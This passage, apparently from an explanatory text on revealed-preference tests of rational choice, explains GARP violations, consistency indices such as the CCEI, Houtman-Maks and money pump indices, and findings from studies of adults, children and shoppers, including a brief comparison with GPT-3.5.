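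When a subject leaves money unspent, the tester has to decide what counts as the budget. Suppose the buyer in the first table had taken (5, 3) on the second occasion, spending 13 of her 20 dollars. If the tester uses the amount spent as her budget, she could not have afforded (4, 8), which cost 16 dollars, and the contradiction disappears. If the tester uses the full 20 dollars, the contradiction remains, but the second choice also fails the test by itself, because she could have bought more of both goods with the 7 dollars left over. Using the amount spent is the usual convention, but it can hide waste or arithmetic mistakes, so it makes sense to report how often a subject's spending differed from the money available.

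A tester who treats an exact tie in cost as a strict preference will find a violation in every choice, because each bundle costs exactly what the buyer paid for it and so would count as strictly preferred to itself. But ignoring ties will miss real violations. Suppose someone buys (2, 8) at prices (1, 1) and then (8, 2) at prices (2, 1). At the first prices both bundles cost 10 dollars, so she likes (2, 8) at least as much as (8, 2). At the second prices she paid 18 dollars for (8, 2) when (2, 8) would have cost only 12, so she strictly prefers (8, 2). Together these choices violate GARP, even though only the second preference is strict.

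Andrews points out that a tie like this can also make the critical cost efficiency index equal 1 even though GARP fails, because shrinking the budgets by any amount breaks the first comparison and removes the cycle. He proves that the problem has probability zero if the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the chooser always spends the whole budget. The proof also assumes that each choice depends only on the prices and income in that task, and that income is either fixed or drawn independently of the prices.

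Computer arithmetic can create or destroy ties too. In the usual floating-point format, three units at 0.1 dollars come to slightly more than 0.3. Suppose someone buys three apples at 0.1 dollars each when a melon costs 0.3, and later buys a melon for 3 dollars when apples cost 1 dollar each. The three apples and the melon cost the same both times, so she may be indifferent between them. But the program will treat the first choice as a strict preference for the apples and report a violation. Working in whole cents avoids this, as does treating very small differences as ties.

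### Counting violations

Researchers count violations in several ways, and the counts can differ widely for the same record. Demetry and colleagues count every ordered pair x and y found in the fourth step, up to T(T − 1) for T choices. Researchers who test only for direct conflicts count each pair once, up to T(T − 1)/2. Harbaugh and colleagues count the choices involved in at least one violation, up to T.

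| Record | Ordered pairs, with chains | Directly conflicting pairs | Choices involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goods: (4, 8), (9, 2), (10, 10) | 2 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Three goods: one unit each time | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Even the first method can count one conflict as one violation or two. The conflict between (4, 8) and (9, 2) counts twice because both preferences are strict, while the one between (2, 8) and (8, 2) counts once because it involves a tie. Boelaert's R function *checkGarp* lists only the first violators it finds, so the length of its list is not a count of violations.

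Dividing the number of violations by the maximum doesn't make records of different lengths fully comparable, because the result also depends on how many choices play no part in a violation. If the buyer in the first table had stopped after two purchases, both ordered pairs would be violations. Her purchase of (10, 10) lowers the share to a third without making the first two choices any more consistent.

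None of these counts reflects how much money is involved. The person who rounded to (6, 7) and (7, 6) has two violations by the first method, and so does the buyer of (4, 8) and (9, 2). The first person could have saved 1 dollar each time by buying the other bundle, while the second could have saved 7 dollars one time and 4 dollars the other.

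## Measuring how far choices depart from consistency

A pass/fail GARP test becomes harder to pass as the number of choices grows. Suppose a careful person has an independent 2% chance, at each choice, of a slip that causes a violation. She fails a test of 10 choices about 18% of the time and a test of 50 choices about 64% of the time, although she is equally careful in both. A pass/fail result also doesn't show how serious the slips are.

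Economists therefore also use scores to measure how far choices depart from consistency. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina sort these scores by whether they measure how much adjustment it takes to remove the violations, how many violations there are, or both. The three choices from the previous section can show how the main scores work. The buyer spends 20 dollars each time, first on (4, 8) at prices (1, 2), then on (9, 2) at prices (2, 1), and then on (10, 10) at prices (1, 1). On the first occasion (9, 2) would have cost 13 dollars, and on the second (4, 8) would have cost 16, so the first two purchases form a cycle. The third is not part of any cycle.

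### Shrinking every budget by the same fraction

Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, in 1973. The tester multiplies every budget by a fraction e when comparing bundles, so that x_t counts as directly revealed preferred to x_s only if

p_t·x_s ≤ e × p_t·x_t

and strictly so if the left side is smaller. At e = 1 this is the ordinary definition. As e falls, fewer bundles count as affordable and comparisons drop out, until no violation is left.

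CCEI = the least upper bound of the values of e at which the choices satisfy GARP

The buyer's preference for (4, 8) over (9, 2) holds as long as e is at least 13/20 = 0.65, and her preference for (9, 2) over (4, 8) holds as long as e is at least 16/20 = 0.80. The choices form a cycle only when both preferences hold. They still fail at exactly 0.80, because the second budget is then 16 dollars, which is enough to buy (4, 8), but they pass at any lower value. The CCEI is therefore 0.80, the upper limit of the passing values.

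A cycle breaks at the comparison in which the rejected bundle cost the largest fraction of what the buyer spent. When choices violate GARP, the CCEI is the lowest such fraction among all the violating cycles. It depends only on the worst cycle, so adding milder ones would not change it.

### Treating each budget separately

Hal Varian's 1990 index gives each budget its own factor e_t and uses the factors closest to 1 that remove all violations. Cutting the first factor to just below 0.65 or the second to just below 0.80 breaks the buyer's cycle. The second cut is smaller, so the index is (1, 0.8, 1), with 0.8 as the limit approached from below. Averaging the three factors gives a single number, 0.933.

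"Closest" needs a definition. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, consider minimizing

(Σ (1 − e_t)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

for any ρ of at least 1. With ρ = 1 the tester minimizes the total of the cuts. A higher ρ puts more weight on large cuts, and as ρ grows without limit only the largest one matters, which brings back the CCEI.

The Houtman-Maks index, from 1985, allows only factors of 0 and 1, so the tester either keeps a choice or drops it:

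Houtman-Maks index = size of the largest subset that satisfies GARP ÷ number of choices

Dropping either of the buyer's first two purchases leaves a consistent pair, so her index is 2/3. The index can make choices look more consistent than a count of the choices involved in violations would. In a four-choice example from Engle-Warnick and Mishagina, every choice is involved in some violation, directly or through a chain, but dropping one of them removes all the violations, so the index is 3/4.

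### Pricing the cycles

The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, starts from what a trader could gain. Suppose a trader can buy at both of the first two sets of prices. He gets (9, 2) at the first prices for 13 dollars and (4, 8) at the second prices for 16, or 29 dollars in all. He then supplies the buyer with each bundle on the occasion when she chose it, for the 20 dollars she paid. He makes 11 dollars, and she ends up with the same bundles as before. For a cycle of choices 1, 2, …, m, where x_(m+1) means x_1 again,

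money pump index = Σ p_i·(x_i − x_(i+1)) ÷ Σ p_i·x_i

which here is (7 + 4)/40 = 0.275.

A record with several cycles has a money pump value for each one. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives a three-choice example with cycle values of 0.250, 0.125 and 0.200. Their mean is 0.192, their median 0.200 and their maximum 0.250, so a tester has to say which one they are reporting.

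Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead ask for the cheapest way to break all the cycles. Dropping a comparison costs the difference between what the buyer spent and what the rejected bundle would have cost:

minimum cost index = smallest total cost of comparisons to drop ÷ total spending

The buyer's two comparisons are worth 7 and 4 dollars. Dropping the second is enough, and her index is 4/60 = 0.067.

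The next table compares her full record, her record if she stops after two purchases, and the record of the person in the previous section who rounded to (6, 7) and (7, 6). A consistent chooser would score 1 on the first three indices and 0 on the other two.

| Index | (4, 8), (9, 2) | (4, 8), (9, 2), (10, 10) | (6, 7), (7, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Varian, average factor | 0.90 | 0.933 | 0.975 |
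| Houtman-Maks | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Money pump | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| Minimum cost | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.025 |

Adding the harmless third purchase improves three of the scores but does not change the CCEI or the money pump index. The Houtman-Maks index is the same for the rounded record as for the much worse one in the first column, because it depends on how many choices the tester must drop to make the rest consistent, not on how large the violations are.

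### One bad choice or many

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) describes two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between two sets of tastes. Under the first set, a shopper spends 90% of the budget on good 2, and under the second, 90% on good 1. Both shoppers have a budget of 1 in each of ten periods, with prices of (1/3, 1) in odd periods and (1/2, 1/2) in even ones. Alice uses the first set of tastes for nine periods and the second only in the last, while Bob switches every period. Echenique shows that both have a CCEI of 0.8, although Alice's first nine choices are consistent with each other.

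We can calculate the other indices from the conflicting pairs of choices. In each pair, one comparison is worth 0.2 and the other 0.4. Alice has 5 such pairs, all involving her last choice, and Bob has 25.

| Index | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Varian, average factor | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Houtman-Maks | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Money pump, each conflicting pair | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Minimum cost | 0.10 | 0.50 |

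The Varian index with ρ = 1 cuts only Alice's last budget, by 0.4. The CCEI minimizes the largest cut, however many budgets it cuts, so it is 0.8 for both shoppers.

The minimum cost index separates the two most sharply. Dean and Martin designed it to respond to both the number and the severity of violations, but it also grows with the number of choices recorded. If Bob kept switching for twenty periods, he would have 100 conflicting pairs, and his index would double to 1.0 without any change in how he chooses. Comparisons are therefore safest between people who made the same number of choices.

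In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) propose the swaps index for choices from menus without prices. For a given ranking of the options, the tester counts the available options ranked above each chosen one and adds up the counts. The index is based on the best ranking, which is the one with the smallest total. Suppose someone picks apple over pear, pear over plum, and apple over plum. If she then picks pear from all three, the best ranking needs one swap, because only apple ranks above pear. If she picks plum instead, it needs two. The Houtman-Maks index is 3/4 in both cases. Apesteguia and Ballester also use the best ranking to judge which options are good for the person, so the swaps measure a loss of welfare.

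### Which indices are hard to compute

The CCEI is quick to compute because it can only equal 1 or one of the cost ratios in the record. For the three-choice buyer, the ratios below 1 are 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.80. A program sorts the ratios, tests GARP at the middle one, discards the half that cannot contain the CCEI, and repeats. Cherchye and colleagues prove that this takes little more time than a few GARP checks. Varian's older method repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1 instead, and ten checks locate the CCEI to within 0.001.

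The Varian index is much harder to compute, because the tester has to search over combinations of cuts. Cherchye and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it in time that grows only as a power of the number of choices, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no method that fast can guarantee an approximation of the Houtman-Maks index within a fixed factor of the answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that the minimum cost index is NP-hard too.

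These results concern the worst case. Demuynck and Rehbeck restate all three measures as problems for standard optimization software in *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*. Kader describes this software as typically very fast, so the measures should rarely be hard to compute for an experiment with 25 or 50 choices per person.

The average money pump index is also hard to compute. With 25 choices there are about 1.2 trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, and Bart Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that computing the exact mean is NP-hard. They also showed how to find the largest and smallest values quickly. Many researchers look only at short cycles. Kader instead estimates the mean by sampling groups of cycles from which all the others can be constructed. On grocery purchases by 396 households that violated GARP, this method took seconds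 and its results closely matched those from cycles of up to four choices, so using only short cycles seems to have made little difference for these data.

### Does 0.8 mean that 20% of the money was wasted?

Choi and colleagues describe 1 minus the CCEI as an upper bound on the fraction of income that a person "wastes" through inconsistent choices. They conclude from their subjects' average CCEI of 0.881 that people wasted as much as 12% of their earnings. Many other researchers describe the measure similarly, often without calling it an upper bound.

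Echenique objects that waste means spending more than necessary to reach some goal, and asks what the goal is. The goal can't be the shopper's utility, since no utility function fits her choices. It might be to get the same bundles for less, but then the possible savings don't match the CCEI. The three-choice buyer's CCEI of 0.8 suggests that she wasted 20%. She could have saved 4 of her 40 dollars (10%) by buying both (4, 8) and (9, 2) at the second set of prices, or 11 dollars (27.5%) by buying each at the other's prices. In Echenique's own two-choice example, which also has a CCEI of 0.8, swapping the prices saves 35%.

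The best defence of the index is a more careful statement of what it means. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, show that if a shopper's CCEI is 0.9, then under some well-behaved utility function she could have saved no more than about 10% on any occasion while reaching the same utility. They also show that under every well-behaved utility function, she could have saved about 10% on at least one occasion. Echenique accepts and recommends this wording.

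The CCEI describes the shopper's worst occasion, under the utility function most favorable to the shopper, rather than her income as a whole. Under one such function, the three-choice buyer overspent by about 20% on the second occasion and by nothing on the other two, a total of 4 dollars out of 60. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) contrasts the CCEI, which takes the largest share wasted in any period, with an additive measure that divides total inefficiency by total spending.

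A perfect score doesn't rule out waste in the everyday sense. Polisson and Quah describe a shopper who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). She satisfies GARP and spends 10 dollars. If she had bought the larger bundle at the lower prices and the smaller one at the higher prices, she would have spent 8. The theory allows for this because she may have had a reason to want more on the second occasion, such as a holiday.

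Echenique also doubts that a higher CCEI always means a more rational person. One of his two examples is Alice and Bob. In the other, a shopper again has two sets of tastes, and her CCEI rises from 0.42 towards 0.50 as these move further apart. This second example is less convincing because it depends on how one measures the distance between the tastes. At the start, the shopper splits her money evenly between goods 1 and 2 in one period and between goods 3 and 4 in the next. By the end, she spends nearly all of it on good 1 and then on good 3. Echenique's measure, the sum of the squared differences between the budget shares, doubles, but the sum of the absolute differences stays the same. He calls his choice of measure arbitrary but reasonable, and offers Alice and Bob as a case that does not depend on it.

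Even when the ranking is right, the size of a difference may not mean much. In *Measuring Rationality*, Allen and Rehbeck (2019) found that correlations between rationality scores and personal characteristics can change sign when the scores are measured in dollars instead of percentages. A household that overspends by 3% of $1,000 loses $30, while one that overspends by 5% of $400 loses only $20 but has the worse percentage score. Allen and Rehbeck found less of this problem in experimental data.

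### A perfect score for inconsistent choices

In the previous section's example of a tie, someone bought (2, 8) for 10 dollars when (8, 2) cost the same, and later paid 18 dollars for (8, 2) when (2, 8) would have cost 12. These choices violate GARP, but their CCEI is 1 because any cut to the first budget, however small, removes the cycle. The Varian factors are also both 1, and the minimum cost index is 0 because dropping a tie costs nothing. The violation does show up in the Houtman-Maks index, which is 1/2, and the money pump index, which is 6/28 = 0.214.

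Andrews proves in two steps that continuously random prices avoid this problem. The first step shows that ties have zero probability. A tie occurs when the prices on one occasion make a bundle from another occasion cost exactly the available income. With two goods, the price pairs that do this lie on a single line in the plane of possible prices, and a continuous distribution gives a line zero probability. There are finitely many pairs of choices, so the chance of any tie is also zero. The second step shows that without ties, every link in a violating cycle is strict, so all its cost ratios are below 1. The CCEI cannot exceed the largest of these ratios, so it is also below 1.

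The lemma does not cover a fixed list of prices, or random prices that the tester rounds before showing them. Echenique cites work by James Murphy and Samiran Banerjee, who argue from data that such hidden violations are not as rare as one might think. Reporting whether the choices pass GARP alongside the CCEI takes no extra work and removes the ambiguity.

The indices that do register ties can jump when a choice changes only slightly. If the second purchase in the example had been (8, 2.01), it would have cost 10.01 dollars on the first occasion, and there would be no violation. This change of a hundredth of a unit would reduce the money pump index from 0.214 to 0. Andrews prefers the CCEI for training language models partly because it changes continuously with the choices. An index is called accurate if it gives a perfect score exactly when a well-behaved utility function rationalizes the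 choices. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) shows that the CCEI, Varian and swaps indices are continuous but inaccurate, and that the Houtman-Maks index is accurate but discontinuous.

### Cutoffs

Researchers often count people as close enough to rational if their CCEI is at least 0.95, or sometimes 0.90. Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because it resembles the usual level of statistical significance, and acknowledged that the number had no real basis. The choice of threshold still affects how many people count as close enough to rational. Among the subjects of Choi and colleagues, 45.2% score above 0.95, but only 22.8% of those have no violations.

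A cutoff that is strict on one test can be easy to reach by chance on another. In the two-budget test from the section on design, the chooser has 20 dollars to spend at prices (1, 2) and then at prices (2, 1). To score below 0.95, a chooser must buy fewer than 6 units of A on the first budget and fewer than 6 units of B on the second. Each amount can range from 0 to 20, so a chooser who picks at random scores below 0.95 with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The other 91% of random choosers reach the cutoff of 0.95, and 93% reach 0.90. On the 25 budgets of Choi and colleagues, random choosers average 0.659, so a score of 0.95 there is evidence of consistency.

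It is therefore better to compare a score with what random choices would produce on the same budgets. Echenique describes a test by Laurens Cherchye and colleagues that takes random behaviour as the default and rejects it if the CCEI is high enough. But such a benchmark doesn't make scores from different designs fully comparable. In another of Echenique's examples, a shopper with an income of 1 spends 98% of it on good 2 the first time and 98% on good 3 the second. At prices (1, 1, 0.1) and then (1, 0.1, 1), her CCEI is about 0.2. If the second prices are (0.1, 1, 1) instead, she has no violations. A random chooser does equally well on both pairs of budgets, since they differ only in the order of the goods.

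### Which scores to report

The best index depends on the question. The CCEI suits claims about the worst single occasion, and the money pump index suits claims about how much money a trader could extract from the chooser. The Houtman-Maks index suits claims about how much of the record one preference can explain, and it is the easiest to adapt to unusual kinds of choice. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for people who want to be near a favourite point instead of having more of everything. In that setting, there is no natural point to shrink the budgets towards. For records of equal length, the minimum cost index combines the number of violations with their size.

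Echenique recommends reporting several measures with their strengths and weaknesses, and some researchers already do. Chen and colleagues, for example, base their main results for GPT-3.5 on the CCEI and check them with the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices. Differences between the scores can also help explain the inconsistencies. A low CCEI with a high Houtman-Maks index, as in Alice's case, suggests one or two bad choices, which the tester can check for a misread price or a mistyped number. A high CCEI with a low Houtman-Maks index suggests many small inconsistencies, which rounding could explain.

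## What tests of adults have found

Most adults contradict themselves at least once on a long enough budget test. But the contradictions are usually small, and nearly every group economists have tested scores far better than random choosers would. The share of people who violate GARP is, by itself, a poor guide to how consistent people are. It ranges from 10% in a well-known experiment on giving to 77% in one on gambling, and much of that gap comes from differences between the tests.

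### Patients and students choosing real goods

In 1973, Raymond Battalio and colleagues studied 38 psychiatric patients who earned tokens for work and spent them in the hospital's shop. Half of the patients made inconsistent purchases. But the researchers had two independent records of what people bought, which disagreed because of mistakes in counting and classifying the goods. Such mistakes could explain the inconsistencies of all but two patients, so the true share of inconsistent patients could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%.

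The true violation rate could even be higher, since recording errors can also hide a violation. The study had other problems too. Some patients could shop outside the hospital or got food from visitors. Nobody controlled how many tokens they spent, so some of their budgets may never have crossed. Their tastes may also have changed between weeks. Sippel (1997), in *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, set out to avoid these problems and those of other early studies.

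Sippel had students come to his laboratory in Bonn one at a time and spend an hour there with nothing to do except consume what they had ordered. They could order minutes of music videos, a computer game or magazines, and grams of cola, orange juice, coffee, sweets or snacks. Before the hour began, each student filled in ten order sheets with different prices and budgets, and a random draw decided which order they received. A computer did the arithmetic, and students often went back to correct their orders.

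Even so, 24 of the 42 students violated GARP: 5 of 12 in a first experiment in 1993 and 19 of 30 in a second in 1995. Most did so rarely. All 45 pairs of the ten budgets crossed, but the median student in 1995 had just one GARP violation. The orders also followed recognizable tastes. Some students never ordered coffee at any price, and several switched between cola and orange juice depending on which was cheaper.

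The violations were also small. When Sippel shrank every budget to 95% of its size, only 4 of the 42 students remained inconsistent. The design explains part of this improvement. In 1995, after each student had filled in the first sheet, he set the other nine budgets so that each one exactly covered the cost of the first bundle. Suppose a student first buys (4, 8) at prices (1, 2) for 20 dollars. At prices (2, 1) the same bundle costs 16 dollars, so her new budget is 16 dollars. If she spends it on (6, 4), which would have cost only 14 dollars at the first prices, she violates GARP. She has bought more of the good that became more expensive, although she could have kept her old bundle. Her CCEI is still 1, because the two bundles cost the same at the new prices.

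At least 14 students in 1995 responded to a price change in this way, and shrinking the budgets would have erased those contradictions, however large. In the 1993 experiment, which had no such adjustment, one of the five students who had violated GARP remained inconsistent at 95%. This also suggests that the violations were minor, though the sample was very small.

Sippel thought that shrinking the budgets made sense for noisy survey data but not for careful laboratory choices. He took his results as support for bounded rationality, the view that people decide with limited attention and powers of calculation. He also tested whether a slip on one order sheet could explain the violations, by raising a student's order of one good by between 2% and 100% and cutting another to keep spending the same. This hardly changed the results for students with many violations, but for those with only one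 or two, some such change could make all their choices consistent. Since the median was one violation, a single slip could account for many of the failures.

### Giving and gambling

Generous choices can also be tested for consistency. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether a stable preference could explain how people share money when the price of giving varies between rounds. In this experiment, also covered in the discussion of power above, subjects faced eight or eleven budgets, and 18 of the 176 subjects (about 10%) violated GARP.

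An abstract on Miller's website gives a higher figure for consistent choices, over 98% of subjects, which would leave at most three violators. That figure probably counts people with very small violations as consistent. By either figure, giving money away doesn't look like confusion. The failure rate is low partly because 40 subjects always kept everything and so could not fail. Among the other 136, about 13% violated GARP.

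Gambles give people more opportunities to choose inconsistently. In 2007, Syngjoo Choi, Raymond Fisman, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv had 93 students and staff at Berkeley divide points between two accounts, each equally likely to pay out, on 50 budgets. The participants' mean CCEI was 0.954, and 60 scored above 0.95. Choi and colleagues later gave the task to 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel, who each made 25 choices over the internet and had the average CCEI of 0.881 mentioned earlier.

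Scores varied widely around that average. Choi and colleagues found no GARP violations for 269 people, or 22.8% of the whole Dutch sample. Another 265 violated GARP but scored above 0.95. On average, dropping between two and three of a person's 25 choices made the rest consistent. The median score was 0.930, far above the 0.659 that random choosers averaged, but a tenth of the sample scored 0.676 or less, little or no better than chance.

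Random choice is an extreme comparison, and the researchers also simulated people who want to maximize utility but sometimes miss. In these simulations the probability of choosing bundle x is

Pr(x) = e^(γU(x)) ÷ (the integral of the same expression over the budget line)

where U is the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. When γ is 0, every point on the line is equally likely. As γ rises, the simulated person picks better bundles more often, and costly mistakes become rarer than cheap ones. From this comparison, an earlier version of the study concluded that many subjects' violations were small enough to come from what Choi and colleagues call a "trembling hand".

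### Why so many fail one test and so few another

The table puts the main studies side by side. A dash marks a figure not included in the comparison.

| Study | Subjects | Goods | Budgets | Violate GARP | CCEI | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalio and colleagues, 1973 | 38 psychiatric patients | Goods in a hospital shop | Changed weekly | 5% to 50% | – | – |
| Sippel | 42 students | 8 foods, drinks and pastimes | 10 | 57% | At least 90% reach 0.95 | – |
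| Andreoni and Miller | 176 people | Money for oneself and for another | 8 or 11 | 10% | – | 75% violate GARP on 8 budgets |
| Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv, 2007 | 93 students and staff | Money in two accounts | 50 | – | Mean 0.954; 65% above 0.95 | – |
| Choi and colleagues | 1,182 Dutch adults | Money in two accounts | 25 | 77% | Mean 0.881; 45% above 0.95 | Mean 0.659; all violate GARP |

The number of budgets explains much of the gap between the 10% and 77% failure rates. Eight budgets form 28 pairs, while 25 form 300. With two goods, anyone who violates GARP has at least one pair of choices in direct conflict. As a crude approximation, if each pair had the same independent chance of conflict, that chance would have to be about 0.5% for 22.8% of the Dutch subjects to get through 300 pairs without one. On 28 pairs, the same people would fail about 13% of the time, which is close to the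 10% in the giving experiment.

The same calculation predicts a failure rate of only 20% for Sippel's ten budgets, compared with the 57% he found. The gap probably arose partly because dividing a budget among eight goods is hard and students could specify amounts very finely. In 1995, the test was also more demanding because each later budget passed exactly through the bundle that the student had picked first. Longer cycles among the eight goods don't explain the gap, since 22 students in 1995 violated the weak axiom, which compares two choices at a time, and the same number violated the strong axiom, which also covers chains.

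The Berkeley subjects scored higher than the Dutch even though they made twice as many choices, and adding choices to a record can lower its CCEI but never raise it. The difference must therefore come from the people or the setting rather than the length of the test. Students and staff in a laboratory may be better at such tasks than the general public, or they may pay more attention than people answering at home.

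Chen and colleagues collected mean CCEIs from earlier studies of people. These ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 and averaged 0.918, which suggests that people are usually neither perfectly consistent nor close to random. The people they tested for comparison with GPT-3.5 averaged between 0.963 and 0.985, depending on the goods. The average of 0.918 is a poor threshold for judging a new subject because the earlier studies used different budgets.

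### Age, education and income

Choi and colleagues could compare consistency across the population because the Dutch panel already had information about its members. The last column of this table shows the highest score among the least consistent tenth of each group.

| Group | Mean CCEI | Median | Lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.676 |
| Aged 16 to 34 | 0.920 | 0.979 | 0.734 |
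| Aged 65 or over | 0.843 | 0.882 | 0.595 |
| Low education | 0.863 | 0.906 | 0.665 |
| High education | 0.899 | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| Household income under €2,500 a month | 0.856 | 0.911 | 0.617 |
| Household income of €5,000 a month or more | 0.901 | 0.968 | 0.729 |

These characteristics overlap. For example, older people in the Netherlands tend to have less schooling. Choi and colleagues separated them with a regression, which estimates the difference associated with each characteristic while holding the others constant. The largest gaps were 5.1 percentage points for older subjects, 3.3 for those with low incomes, 2.6 for those with little education and 2.4 for women. The estimates were almost identical after the researchers corrected for which panel members had agreed to take part.

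The groups still overlap heavily. The standard deviation of the CCEI across the whole sample is 0.141, far larger than any of these gaps. In an analysis in the study's appendix that uses a version of the Varian index instead of the CCEI, age, sex, education, income, occupation and family situation together explain less than 8% of the variation in consistency between people.

The age gap is also hard to interpret, because a single survey can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Clicking on a line on a screen may have been less familiar to 70-year-olds than to 25-year-olds, which would explain part of the gap.

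### Consistency and household wealth

The best-known finding from the Dutch study concerns wealth. Choi and colleagues compared each household's wealth, averaged over 2008 and 2009, with the CCEI of the person most involved in its finances. Wealth included savings, shares, property and business assets, minus debts, but not pensions. The main analysis covered 517 households in which that person was at least 35. It controlled for household income, the number of children, whether the person had a partner, and the person's age, sex, education and occupation.

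A CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth (p = 0.017). Including younger people lowered the figure to about 15%, and the published range is 15% to 19%. For example, if two households have the same income and similar people, and one has 100,000 euros, the other would be expected to have about 118,000 euros on average if the person managing its money scored one standard deviation higher on the test.

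The estimated link between consistency and wealth barely changed when the researchers controlled for income in 2004 and 2006, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. They added these controls because consistent people may have earned more in the past, be more cautious, or expect to live longer and save accordingly. The estimate fell somewhat but did not disappear when they also controlled for scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Each extra correct answer on that test went with about 12% more wealth. The correlation between these scores and the CCEI was only 0.19, so the budget test seems to measure more than skill at such puzzles.

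The evidence is weaker in two other respects. First, the main analysis used the logarithm of wealth, which excluded 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets, where poor decisions might matter most. An analysis in euros, which can include them, gave a less precise result (p = 0.054). Second, the result depends on the index used. For the main sample, the appendix repeats the analysis with the Houtman-Maks index and with a version of the Varian index that gives only the lowest budget factor. Its estimates, combined with the standard deviations in the full sample, imply that one standard deviation goes with roughly 16% more wealth on the Houtman-Maks index and 12% on the Varian index, but only the Houtman-Maks estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level.

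Even a robust association between consistency and wealth would not show that consistency makes people wealthier, because consistency was not randomly assigned. The controls did not include inheritances, for example, and people from wealthy families may have had both more money and more practice at handling it. Most households had also built up their wealth long before the test, so managing money may have made people more consistent instead of the other way round. The estimate holds up with many controls, which is some evidence against hidden causes, but only if those causes resemble the ones the researchers could measure.

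Consistency might lead to wealth through decisions about housing and savings. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home. Buying was often a good financial decision because Dutch tax law let homeowners deduct their mortgage interest in full. Higher scorers also kept somewhat less of their wealth in current and savings accounts, which earn little. These differences are also correlations, but they fit the idea that the test measures a general ability to make financial decisions.

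### Evidence from a randomized experiment in Malawi

In 2018, Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Syngjoo Choi and two co-authors reported in *Science* on an education experiment in Malawi. A one-year programme gave financial support to randomly assigned girls in secondary school, which reduced absence and dropout. Four years later, the researchers tested how consistent the young women's choices were. Those who had received the support scored higher on average than those who had not.

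Because the assignment was random, family background and natural ability should not differ systematically between the groups. This makes it much more plausible that the link between education and consistency in the Dutch data is partly causal. However, the programme also gave the girls' families money and may have affected the girls' lives in other ways, so the experiment shows the effect of the support as a whole rather than of schooling alone. It also does not show that greater consistency makes people richer, which would require changing consistency itself and following people's wealth.

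### Violations in everyday shopping

In a laboratory, people make unfamiliar choices for small stakes, so it would be useful to know whether they are as consistent when they shop. The older evidence comes from household expenditure surveys, in which families write down what they buy. Sippel reviews such studies from Michigan, Denmark and Switzerland, all of which found inconsistent households. He gives these findings little weight because families forget to record purchases, their tastes change over months or years, and someone who stocks up on coffee one week may buy none the next, whatever the price.

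Supermarket scanners solve the recording problem by registering each item and its price. Supermarket prices also change often, so budgets cross more than they do in annual data. Federico Echenique, SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced the money pump index in 2011 and applied it to scanner records of household food purchases. They found many GARP violations, but most would have let a trader extract only a small share of the household's spending. After allowing for measurement error, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

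This is much the same pattern as in the laboratory, with frequent violations that cost little money. It is weaker evidence about the shoppers themselves, because scanner data don't show what food a household already has or how many people it is feeding. A household that buys more meat in a week when meat is expensive may be choosing inconsistently, or it may be expecting guests.

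## What tests of children and animals have found

Seven-year-olds contradict themselves more often than adults do, but much less often than random choosers would. Rats, pigeons and monkeys also mostly pass these tests, although researchers have given them easier ones. Children who cannot do the arithmetic of a budget can choose from the short menus described earlier, or between two things. Animals can spend a fixed number of lever presses or tokens, but they need many sessions because researchers cannot explain the task to them.

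### Chips and juice at three ages

Harbaugh and colleagues gave their 11 menus of chips and juice to 31 second graders (about 7 years old) and 42 sixth graders (about 11) in public schools in Eugene, Oregon. Every child in class that day took part, so the sample was close to a cross-section of local children. The children had 30 seconds for each menu, then 15 seconds per menu to reconsider. For comparison, 55 economics undergraduates, averaging about 21 years old, took the same test at the first meeting of a microeconomics course, before anyone had mentioned revealed preference.

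The timing mattered because most of the economists who had tried the test first chose corner bundles to avoid looking irrational. The others had some violations.

| Group | Choices involved in a violation (average, out of 11) | No violations | Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random, all bundles equally likely | 8.9 | – | 0.65 |
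| Random, drawn from the subjects' own choices | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

The Afriat index here is a version of the CCEI. The researchers calculated it from the prices underlying the menus, as if subjects could have chosen any mixture on the budget line.

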